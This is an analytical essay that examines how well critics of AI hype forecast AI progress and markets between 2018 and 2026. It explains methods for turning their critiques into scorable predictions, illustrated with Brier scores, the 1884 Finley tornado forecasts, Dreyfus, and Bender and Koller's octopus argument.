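# How Well Critics of AI Hype Have Forecast AI, 2018 to 2026

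## Who the hype critics are and what they argued

Critics of AI hype argue that people exaggerate what AI can do or will do, and they usually also say who benefits from the exaggeration. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the field's vocabulary, quotes a definition of AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) traces public denunciations of hype by AI researchers back to at least the 1980s. Those researchers feared that inflated hopes among funders would lead to disappointment and then to an "AI winter", a period of years when funding for the field dries up.

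The arguments from 2018 to 2026 are about deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and especially about language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers now usually train it further by rewarding successful attempts, and give it tools such as web search. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and much of the dispute is about how much scaling can improve these models.

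Critics who call a claim about AI inflated are often implying a prediction. If a company promises that its system will do a lawyer's work and a critic calls this hype, the critic implies that the system won't. Few critics wrote these predictions down as forecasts, but many of the implied predictions are specific enough to check.

### Promises as a subject of study

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that examines how society, science and technology shape one another. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field's roots to the interwar years and the early Cold War. It credits Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) with giving clear form to the field's approach, which treats scientific facts as products of investigations shaped by social conditions. Writing on AI hype draws on two streams of STS research,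 one on how science works as an institution, including what makes a claim credible, and another on the risks and control of technology.

The sociology of expectations, the part of STS most relevant here, studies how promises about a technology attract money, people and rules to it. Scholars set up an Expectations Network for the subject in 2002. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente wrote the article that later authors usually cite, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which applies their ideas to essays about artificial general intelligence, summarises the central claim that promising a technology draws in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

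*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) uses biotechnology to explain how hype builds and collapses. Innovators need allies and money before they have a product, so they tell a story about the future. Because rival stories compete for the same backers, the promises are "almost necessarily" exaggerated. Once investors, regulators and patients have signed up, each has a role and obligations to the others. Brown follows van Lente in observing that when unforeseen problems appear, advocates promote the technology harder, because doubt is now more dangerous to them, until the effort becomes too great and expectations collapse abruptly.

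Brown's main case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. One member of the British regulatory body recalled that xenotransplantation had seemed "just around the corner" in the 1990s. The animal studies went badly, and the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight. Icelanders put their savings into deCODE, a company that held rights to study the nation's genes, and the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

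Brown says that early hopes are "rarely proportionate to actual future results", and the Expectations Network says much the same. These judgments come from case studies, and researchers tend to pick cases where something went visibly wrong. Nobody in this literature took a sample of promises and worked out what share failed, so it is unclear how far the judgments generalise. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, granted that the dynamics differ from one technology to another in ways that scholars did not understand well. They also described two patterns. In a hype–disappointment cycle, expectations rise and then collapse, though they may grow again afterwards. In a promise–requirement cycle, a vague promise leads to specific requirements, funding and projects, and the gap between promise and technology may close over several rounds.

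One of Brown's own examples shows how hard it can be to score a forecast. In 2003 the British government suggested that regulators would license gene therapies within five to ten years, and critics called its plan too optimistic. The European Commission licensed one, Glybera, in 2012, so the prediction came true more or less on time. But hardly any patients received the drug, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

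### Performativity

These arguments rest on performativity, the power of a statement about the future to help bring that future about or prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI destroys civilisation, credits the sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie with the economic version, in which theories, indices and models can help create the reality they are supposed to measure.

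Moore's Law is the easiest example to follow. It is the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, roughly every two years. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, explains why it held for so long. Making chips takes many interdependent steps, carried out by firms that cannot fully see one another's plans, and a change to one step has to be planned years ahead. Everyone therefore needs a common target. Moore's Law supplied it, an industry roadmap turned it into benchmarks for nearly every part of the process, and each firm kept pace because it believed that its suppliers and competitors would. Mody does not think that belief did all the work, since silicon had to cooperate too. (The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and puts the trend in the materials themselves, with people having little power to hurry it.)

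Showing that a forecast serves the forecaster's interests, and is partly a way to raise money, does not show that it is false, though STS is often used that way in arguments about AI. The fundraising may even make the forecast more likely to come true, if the money buys what the technology was missing. Introducing a discussion of hype research in Tech Policy Press's *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* in March 2026, Justin Hendrix said that the trillions invested in AI both require the hype and cause it. Whether the forecasts then come true, as Moore's Law did, or fail, as Imutran's did, depends on facts about the technology that a study of promises doesn't supply.

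The founders of the subfield were careful to avoid prediction, though later writers on AI have often been less so. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed looking *at* the future instead of *into* it, meaning that they would study how people use expectations about the future to gather resources and coordinate.

### Four groups of critics

The best-known critics of AI hype are mostly not scholars of science and technology studies (STS). It helps to sort them by the kind of claim they make, because a failed forecast by one is not evidence against another.

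Among STS scholars and historians of technology, the sociologist Harry Collins came closest to making a direct claim about what AI could do. In *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins (2018) argued that it was still impossible to foresee machines embedded in society well enough to do without human input. According to a review by Timms (2018), *Computer says: Don't care*, Collins reasoned that AI would never become part of human culture until it could use language as flexibly as humans do, and that the designers of deep learning were not aiming for that. Collins worried less about superintelligence than about people handing over daily life to stupid machines, such as the airline system that did not recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same man.

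Others in this group say less about what the machines can do. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that both promoters and critics talk about "AI" as if it were one definite thing. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, treats artificial intelligence as a brand that people have attached to a changing set of techniques since the 1950s. Peter Norton, a historian of the car, argues that driverless vehicles are the latest in a long series of promises that keep people dependent on driving. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, objects to exaggerated stories from both boosters and critics.

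*Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024), by David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks, contains more checkable claims than any other essay from this group. They argue that calling a technology inevitable is a sales pitch, and that makers and investors push it into offices and infrastructure early, often before it works, so that it will be hard to remove later. They compare this with IBM, which rearranged its customers' workplaces to suit its computers. Besides this historical and sociological argument, they also claim that language models will keep producing confident errors because no clear fix exists, that the tools often lower workers' productivity, and that the bubble is already deflating.

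Among the linguists and AI ethicists, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a language model trained only on the form of text has no access to meaning, so people who see understanding in its output are supplying it themselves. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper with Bender and others. She objects to the race to build ever larger models, with its environmental costs and unexamined training data. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the same institute, objects to using claims about AI to justify worse jobs and worse public services, and hosts a podcast with Bender that critiques examples of hype.

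The technical sceptics know the engineering and mostly want AI to succeed, by some other route or at a slower pace. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that deep learning alone cannot reason reliably and that scaling will not fix this. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the general competence of a human with that skill, and that they underestimate how long deployment takes. He published dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them every year since, which is unusual among these critics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mainly criticise products meant to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that do not work, credits Narayanan with popularising the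 term "snake oil" for them. He and Kapoor consider language models useful but expect their effects to arrive slowly.

Other critics are journalists and commentators, and Ed Zitron is the most prominent of them. In his newsletter, he mainly argues that AI companies spend far more than they earn and that the business cannot last.

These groups overlap. Widder and Hicks thank Hanna for comments on their drafts, and when they mention people who have "long been wise to the hype", they cite Bender, Hanna and Marcus in their notes. Historians who argued that a technology would disappoint needed a technical premise, and they often took it from the linguists and the sceptics.

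### Criti-hype

Vinsel sharply criticized the critics themselves. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* puts it, "both needs and feeds on hype". Such critics accept the industry's claims about what a product can do, but argue that its power is harmful rather than beneficial.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, criticizes Senator Jeff Merkley's warning that emotion-recognition software could help governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper argues that a rule based on this fear would leave people unprotected in hiring and in most criminal investigations. It also argues that such a rule would support vendors' claim that their software can read emotions, and so help them sell it for those uses.

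In 2023 Vinsel extended the argument to language models in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined, and the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Vinsel thought both were promoting "feverish visions of the future" with little connection to what a business could reliably do with the tools. He added that technology forecasters have a terrible record, and quoted Amara's law, that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He did not dwell on the second half of the law, which is awkward for a critic of hype.

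Academics are open to the same charge. In the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in schools, discusses a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that critical scholars chase "barely existing" technologies while ordinary ones do the damage. Selwyn admits that it is tempting to write about emotion detectors and brain-wave headbands in classrooms, though hardly any schools use them. He also doubts that scathing articles are what stopped such products.

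Criti-hype matters for the record because it shows that hype critics disagree about how powerful the technology is. Someone who warns that AI will put illustrators out of work assumes it is fairly good at illustration, which someone who calls it a parrot may not accept. Widder and Hicks avoid this problem by arguing that much of the harm comes from the threat of replacement, which employers can use to hold down wages "however empty" it is. Their argument is coherent and partly independent of what the models can do, but Vinsel's charge depends on it. If systems much stronger than GPT-4 turn out to be dangerous, then the people who signed the 2023 letter were giving a warning, and calling it hype was a mistake about the technology.

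### What the arguments predict

An implied prediction is a claim about future events that must hold if a critique is right, whether or not the critic stated it. Those in the hype literature fall into four kinds:

- Limits on ability: systems of this type will not manage some task. Collins's claim about flexible language belongs here.
- Stalled progress: the systems will stop improving much, usually because scaling will stop paying. Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is the best-known case.
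- Failure in use: whatever the models do in demonstrations, they will prove too unreliable or too costly for real work. Widder and Hicks say this about errors and productivity.
- Collapse of enthusiasm: investment, share prices and public interest will fall. This is Zitron's subject, and the "deflate" in Widder and Hicks's title.

A critic could be right about a bubble and still be wrong about the underlying technology. Internet shares crashed in 2000, for example, but the internet kept growing.

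A prediction is vindicated if what it implied came true, refuted if that failed to happen, and unfalsifiable if no possible event would have counted against it. Each verdict depends on a rule for deciding what counts as the event. The verdicts apply to predictions, so one critic may receive all three. Widder and Hicks report that Microsoft's emissions were 30% higher in 2023 than in 2020, which is true whether or not any bubble deflated. Near the end of the same essay, they ask whether the hype "was always meant to fail", as a way to take profits and lock customers in before reality caught up. They say there may never be a satisfactory answer.

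## How to turn a critique into a prediction and score it

Before anyone can score a critic, someone has to turn the critic's prose into statements that events can settle. That takes a string of small choices, and a careless one can decide the verdict before any evidence comes in. A sensible order of work is:

1. Choose the critics and texts before looking at what happened.
2. Separate forecasts from descriptions of the present and from moral judgements.
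3. Write each forecast so that its opposite is just as clear.
4. Set a deadline.
5. Turn words such as "surely" into a probability.
6. Name the evidence that will settle the matter, and who will judge it.
7. Score.

All of these can be applied to a remark by the historian Thomas Haigh. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh wrote that even if generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) lives up to the hype, "investors will surely be disappointed". He added that history suggests investors in the hottest areas always are. His precedents included the American railroads, which transformed the country but were overbuilt by overexcited European investors, and Cisco, a maker of networking equipment that briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time Haigh wrote, Cisco had higher sales and profits but was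 no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

### Choosing the texts first

The predictions that get quoted tend to be those that turned out very wrong or very right, so a scorer who starts from famous quotations has in effect already looked at the outcomes. The scorer can avoid this by choosing texts with a rule that someone could apply without knowing what happened, such as the twenty most-cited critical essays as of the end of 2022, or every AI column that one magazine ran over two years. The scorer then has to read each text in full. A rule that includes a critic's one rash essay and leaves out ten careful ones will make the critic look rash.

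*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is the main precedent for extracting and judging predictions from old AI texts. Its weakest part is its choice of five famous texts, because a text may be famous partly because it came true. The paper also draws on a better sample of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled that sample by searching the online literature.

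Haigh's sentence does not come from such a sample. Because it is short and bold, it is a useful illustration but would be poor evidence about his record.

### Separating forecasts from everything else

Most of Haigh's column reports observations, not forecasts. He wrote that few if any companies had shown major cost savings from generative AI as of 2024. He also tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. ChatGPT solved the standard version. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching doesn't help (in one, the host opens a door and reveals the car), and ChatGPT advised switching every time. Haigh didn't write that chatbots would never solve the altered puzzles, though a scorer who wanted to embarrass him could turn his test into that prediction.

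Haigh also wrote that the rush to build generative AI into search engines scared him, and no later event can make that false. He asked whether the technology would displace workers and answered "Perhaps", which is consistent with either outcome. He also thought that a technology good at faking intelligence was unlikely to be the best platform for building true intelligence. This resembles a forecast, but people would have to agree on what true intelligence is before they could score it.

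When a scorer has to fill such a gap, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument, whether or not one likes it. They warn against stretching an opponent's claims and narrowing one's own, the opening tricks in Schopenhauer's manual on winning arguments. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. This is a statement that refers indirectly to itself and that a consistent formal system cannot prove. Lucas's argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and colleagues extracted the weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. That prediction is still vague, since almost any difficulty could count as "a problem". They accept that authors may disown predictions extracted this way.

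Haigh's sentence also includes the words "even if," so he was predicting that investors would be disappointed whether or not generative AI itself was a disappointment. Great progress in the models would therefore not count against that prediction.

### Writing the forecast down

To be usable, a forecast that "investors will be disappointed" has to specify which investors, because some do badly in every boom and others do well. In Haigh's own railroad story, for example, J. P. Morgan built his fortune by cheaply consolidating the struggling lines in the 1880s.

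The prediction also has to define disappointment. An investor might lose money, earn less than the stock market, or earn less than they had hoped. The last is closest to the ordinary meaning, but checking it would take a survey of what investors hoped for in 2024. The Cisco example suggests that Haigh meant returns on shares rather than company profits.

Haigh gave no deadline, so his forecast can never be proved wrong, because the disappointment may always be a year away. Critics who say that machines will *never* do something have the opposite problem. Their forecast can be refuted, but it can't come true by any date, so they have no way to earn credit. Readers argued about such claims on the forum LessWrong, under Armstrong's post *AI prediction case study 2*, which gave the team's analysis of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. One reader complained that "never" is not a testable prediction,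 but later conceded after another replied that a single counterexample refutes it, as aircraft refuted Lord Kelvin. The first reader's suggestion is still useful. It was to split the claim into periods, such as "not within five years", and judge each one against the simple guess that nothing will happen.

A deadline chosen once events are under way is seldom neutral. AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, so anyone who now picks the end of 2026 knows that it favors Haigh more than the end of September would have. The end of 2029 is fairer because nobody knows yet what will have happened by then.

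The scorer then has to turn "surely" into a number. About 95% seems right, especially since Haigh backs it with "always". The scorer should draw up one list of equivalents, perhaps 95% for "surely", 90% for a plain "will" and 70% for "probably", and use it for everybody. Otherwise the scorer may take an opponent's confident words literally and treat an ally's as a figure of speech. The same list has to apply to the executives Haigh criticises, including Elon Musk, who by Haigh's account expected superhuman AI within a year or two.

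The starting date can come from Haigh (2025), in *History of artificial intelligence*, who told fellow historians of computing in mid-January that the column had recently gone online. The finished forecast might read:

> There is a 95% chance that money split equally on 14 January 2025 among the companies on a named list of AI shares will return less by 31 December 2029, dividends included, than the same amount invested in the S&P 500.

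The prediction is wrong if the AI investor has earned as much or more. Anyone can check this from published prices, as long as the list of companies comes from a source that existed in January 2025 and not from memory of which companies later did badly.

Haigh might still object to the benchmark, because AI companies have a lot of weight in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Comparing AI shares with it is partly comparing them with themselves. On 4 December 2026 the index was down 1.4% although most US shares were rising, and the chipmaker Nvidia was the biggest drag, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street, even as majority* (2026). An index that gave every company equal weight would reduce this overlap.

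### How the choices reverse the verdict

A few prices from late 2026 show how much depends on these details. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) covers Anthropic's first two days on the stock market and Nvidia's fall from its record. Meanwhile, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). The figures for SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, are from The Korea Times.

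| Investor | Measured on | Benchmark | Result | Disappointed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought Anthropic at the offer price, $83 | 20 November, close | Price paid | Up 7% | No |
| Bought Anthropic at the first-day high, $115.10 | 20 November, close | Price paid | Down 23% | Yes |
| Bought Nvidia at its record, 6 October | 20 November, close | Price paid | Down 47.5% | Yes |
| Bought Nvidia at its record, 6 October | Latest quarter | Company revenue | More than doubled in a year | No |
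| Held SoftBank overnight | 4 December, early trading | Previous close | Up 15% | No |
| Held SoftBank overnight | 4 December, close | Previous close | Down 7% | Yes |

Two people who bought the same company's shares at almost the same time get opposite verdicts, and the SoftBank verdict changes between morning and afternoon. A scorer who favored either verdict on Haigh could find a plausible-looking row to support it. None of the rows is a fair test, because Haigh was writing about the investors of 2024 and probably had more than a few weeks in mind.

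### The Brier score

Once a forecast has a probability and an outcome, the Brier score measures how far apart they are. For a set of *N* forecasts it is

**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²**

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

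At 95%, Haigh's forecast would score 0.0025 if it came true and 0.9025 if it failed. Had the scorer read "surely" as 80%, the two figures would be 0.04 and 0.64, so the translation of one adverb matters a good deal. Here are five invented forecasts by an imaginary critic:

| Invented forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares lag the market over five years | 95% | No | 0.9025 |
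| A robotaxi firm misses its launch date | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| No model passes a certain test this year | 70% | No | 0.4900 |
| A large customer drops its chatbot | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| An AI laboratory goes bankrupt this year | 30% | No | 0.0900 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.6825, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of about 0.34. That is worse than answering 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the first forecast, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

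Now suppose that the critic also makes a hundred forecasts like "at least one chatbot will get a fact wrong next week", each at 99%, and that all of them come true. Each adds 0.0001 to the total, which rises to 1.6925. Divided by 105 forecasts, that gives a score of 0.016. This lower score looks excellent, but the critic is no better at hard questions than before.

The usual repair is to compare the score with that of a baseline, meaning a simple rival forecast on the same questions:

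**Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)**

A skill score of zero means the critic did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means the critic did worse. Suppose the baseline forecaster answers 50% to the five hard questions and 99% to the hundred easy ones. The critic's skill is then −0.35 on the hard questions alone and −0.34 on all 105, so adding the easy questions makes almost no difference. But the baseline has to be sensible. If the baseline forecaster answers 50% even to the easy questions, the critic's skill on all 105 is +0.94.

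### Why correct statements are not skill

Counting correct statements is simpler, but padding inflates that score too. The imaginary critic gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in three of the five hard cases, a score of 60%. Adding the 100 easy cases raises it to 103 out of 105, or 98%.

Weather forecasters argued about how to score predictions in 1884. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts that spring, each stating whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes, and 96.6% of them were right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who had said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

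Yet Finley did know something. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, while 51 tornadoes occurred in all. Gilbert worked out that random guessing at the same rate would have produced about 1.8 hits. There were 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. Gilbert subtracted the lucky hits from both numbers and divided:

**(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) ≈ 0.22**

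Someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero on this measure. The philosopher C. S. Peirce preferred to take the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 55%, and subtract the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm, 2.6%, which gives 0.52. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports a 36% improvement over chance on a third measure. Finley shows skill on all three, but the results differ enough that a scorer should choose the measure before seeing them.

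Critics of hype usually predict that something won't happen, such as a system managing a task or a product shipping on time. Most dramatic things don't happen over any short period, so a critic can build a long record of correct predictions without knowing much about AI. An enthusiast can do the same by predicting every year that computers will get faster.

### The 2014 study and Hubert Dreyfus

Armstrong and colleagues first sorted each prediction by type and by what it rested on, such as a model, a philosophical argument or someone's expertise. They identified its hidden assumptions, asked how it would have looked to a sensible person when it first appeared, and then compared it with what happened. They used the original wording rather than later reinterpretations, because people misremember their failed predictions as correct. To keep an author's reputation from affecting the assessment,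 they suggest imagining that someone else wrote the text, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" used outside judges for only one of its five texts, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil with many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers received the predictions as 172 statements in random order. Of their 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", even though a prediction could pass if it had come true by 2011. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. The reviews may have divided up the predictions differently, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the choice of judges.

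The verdict on Dreyfus is the three authors' own reading. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, opened with four forecasts that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. These forecasts need hardly any extraction. Dreyfus hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with what had happened.

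Dreyfus's own predictions are harder to find because much of the paper describes the state of the field. In 1960, for example, the chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus saw a recurrent pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty, and his forecast comes from his explanation of it. He argued that people tolerate ambiguity, tell the essential from the accidental, and stay dimly aware of things they aren't attending to, and that programs for digital computers lack these abilities. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that only two were programmable. He thought significant progress in the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the human brain.

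Armstrong and colleagues called the predictions in Dreyfus's paper "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. Optimism about AI did fade, decent chess computers were a long way off, and ambiguous language proved very hard for machines. They also thought that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. But he pushed his predictions too far by suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that "non-digital automata" were the long-term future. By 2014, digital computers could beat any human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Armstrong and colleagues called the overall result a "partial vindication". They added that a reasonable person in 1965 would have been wrong to trust the experts over Dreyfus, but would have done so.

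They also called Dreyfus an outsider with no background in AI, though he had unusually good access for an outsider. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had hired him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Simon and Allen Newell led.

Others disputed his reasons. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus kept treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Papert found only confusion in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Computer chess later supported Papert to some extent. Dreyfus had stressed how badly the number of possible moves would hamper search, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied heavily on fast search.

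One LessWrong reader complained instead that Dreyfus always predicted failure and was bound to be right sometimes. A forecaster who answers "never" to every question about AI is no more useful than the man who always says "no tornado", and one success in 1965 proves nothing. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had given specific reasons and was the most correct AI forecaster at the time. The reader was right that testing a forecaster takes many predictions and a baseline. But Dreyfus didn't answer "never" to everything in the 1965 paper, where he also said which areas he expected computers to handle.

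A single grade for Dreyfus hides the difference between his forecasts for the following decade or so, which did well, and his claim about digital computers, which failed. Language models, which run on digital computers, have made that failure plainer since 2014. The word "non-digital" is hard to read as an attack only on the programming methods of his day, though some readers defend him that way. If a scorer averaged all his predictions, the result would depend mostly on how many of each kind the scorer had decided to extract.

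## Predictions that language models could not do certain tasks

Few hype critics named a task that language models would never manage, because a single success would prove the critic wrong. Emily Bender named one in an appendix to a paper with Alexander Koller, another linguist, and Harry Collins deliberately named tests that he predicted models would never pass. Gary Marcus mostly published questions that current models got wrong, and left readers to infer that larger models of the same kind would too.

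### The octopus and the sum

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the case for Bender's view that text alone cannot teach a system what the text means. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Their definitions matter, because defenders of the paper tend to fall back on them. Form is language as anyone can observe it, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for:

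**M ⊆ E × I**

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* is the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means working back from *e* to *i*. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text.

The argument rests on a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable.
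2. An octopus taps the cable. He is superb at spotting statistical patterns, but he starts with no English and can never see the islands.
3. In time he can predict B's replies very well. He knows which words turn up in similar places, but he couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.
4. He cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes fine, since it only has to hang together.
5. A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus sends back the sort of praise B used to send. If A is satisfied, it is because she has read a meaning into his words.
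6. A bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The answer now has to fit real sticks and a real bear, and the octopus has nothing to offer.

Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach what words refer to, so the octopus's messages must eventually differ from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. They say more eavesdropping would not help him, because people always have new things to say and he would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies.

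This last step is the weakest because a learner might extract a procedure from the text that works on cases the text never contained. It could then answer a new message without having grasped its meaning or stored the reply, the only two possibilities the step allows. Addition is one such procedure, and it is the subject of Bender and Koller's most checkable claim.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in the appendices to their paper. They first asked it what to do about a bear, and one of its five completions was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They then gave it "Three plus five equals". Four of the completions gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story. Bender and Koller wrote that the arithmetic problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

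The stronger reading, in which the claim applies beyond the models of the day, fits better because the paper is about what training on text can teach in principle and states that the amount of text is irrelevant. A defender could still argue that "current" covers the whole phrase, which would limit the claim to those models.

On that reading, the claim had already failed when the conference met in July 2020. OpenAI had released its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, at the end of May. GPT-3 was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition and was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. With some solved examples in its prompt, it got 100% of two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

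GPT-3's success with solved examples may not contradict Bender and Koller, who allow that cues declaring what a piece of text stands for may supply something beyond form. But GPT-3 also got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples. It had not simply memorised the answers. The OpenAI team searched the training data for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in following a procedure.

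GPT-3 had not learned to add the way a pocket calculator does. Its score fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and 9% on five-digit ones, so a critic could fairly have predicted that language models would have trouble with long sums. Bender and Koller instead predicted that they would fail at sums as simple as three plus five.

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a calculator or other tools. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked the proofs.

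Bender and Koller's test with the programming language Java is harder to score. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it what a program outputs. They expect it to fail because code alone doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes unit tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a developer would need to equip the model to recognise the tests. Nobody did this for the later models, which still learned to work out the output of short programs. However, those models were also trained on manuals and forum discussions, so they don't meet the test's conditions. Text that gives no evidence of what programs do may not exist outside the thought experiment, since people fill their writing with worked examples and descriptions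 of what happened when they tried something.

### Collins's tests

Collins went further than anyone else in science and technology studies in saying what would prove him wrong. *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) makes two linked predictions. First, a computer must become a full member of ordinary human society before it can speak a language fluently, pass a severe Turing Test and match human intelligence. Second, step-by-step improvement of the techniques of the time will not make it such a member. In a Turing Test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, on the website Conversational Leadership, quotes both predictions.

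The book also has smaller tests that readers can try, which Collins called "disenchantment devices" in an interview. One is to translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. The French pronoun has to be feminine, because "it" refers to the suitcase and *valise* is feminine. If "small" is changed to "big", "it" refers to the trophy and the pronoun has to be masculine. Google Translate used the masculine in both versions.

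*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of Collins's book, describes another test, in which Collins used Google Translate to translate the cricket phrase "I field at short leg" into other languages and back into English. The phrase came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Collins's explanation was that the machine had absorbed patterns of text but had never belonged to a society in which people field at short leg.

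These were failures of 2018 software. The forecast is in the larger argument, which Collins (2021) set out in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* as a scale of six levels. At Level II, people constantly repair a machine's output without noticing. For example, when a calculator converts someone's height from 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, a sensible person rounds it to 175. At Level III, the machine can repair our broken speech as well as we repair its output. Collins placed the AI of 2020 at the top of Level II, still a long way from Level III. To reach Level III, a machine must pass a demanding Turing Test. If one did so without trickery, Collins would be "delighted" to say that human intelligence had been simulated.

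The trophy sentence is a Winograd schema, a type of puzzle in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. Collins had treated these puzzles as a serious obstacle. Before the 2021 paper went to press, the computer scientist Ernest Davis told him that machines now solved about 90% of them. Collins reported this but said it made no difference to his argument, because plenty of similar problems remained and people score around 100%. Davis and Marcus gave the machines more credit, and with three colleagues wrote a history of the puzzles called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

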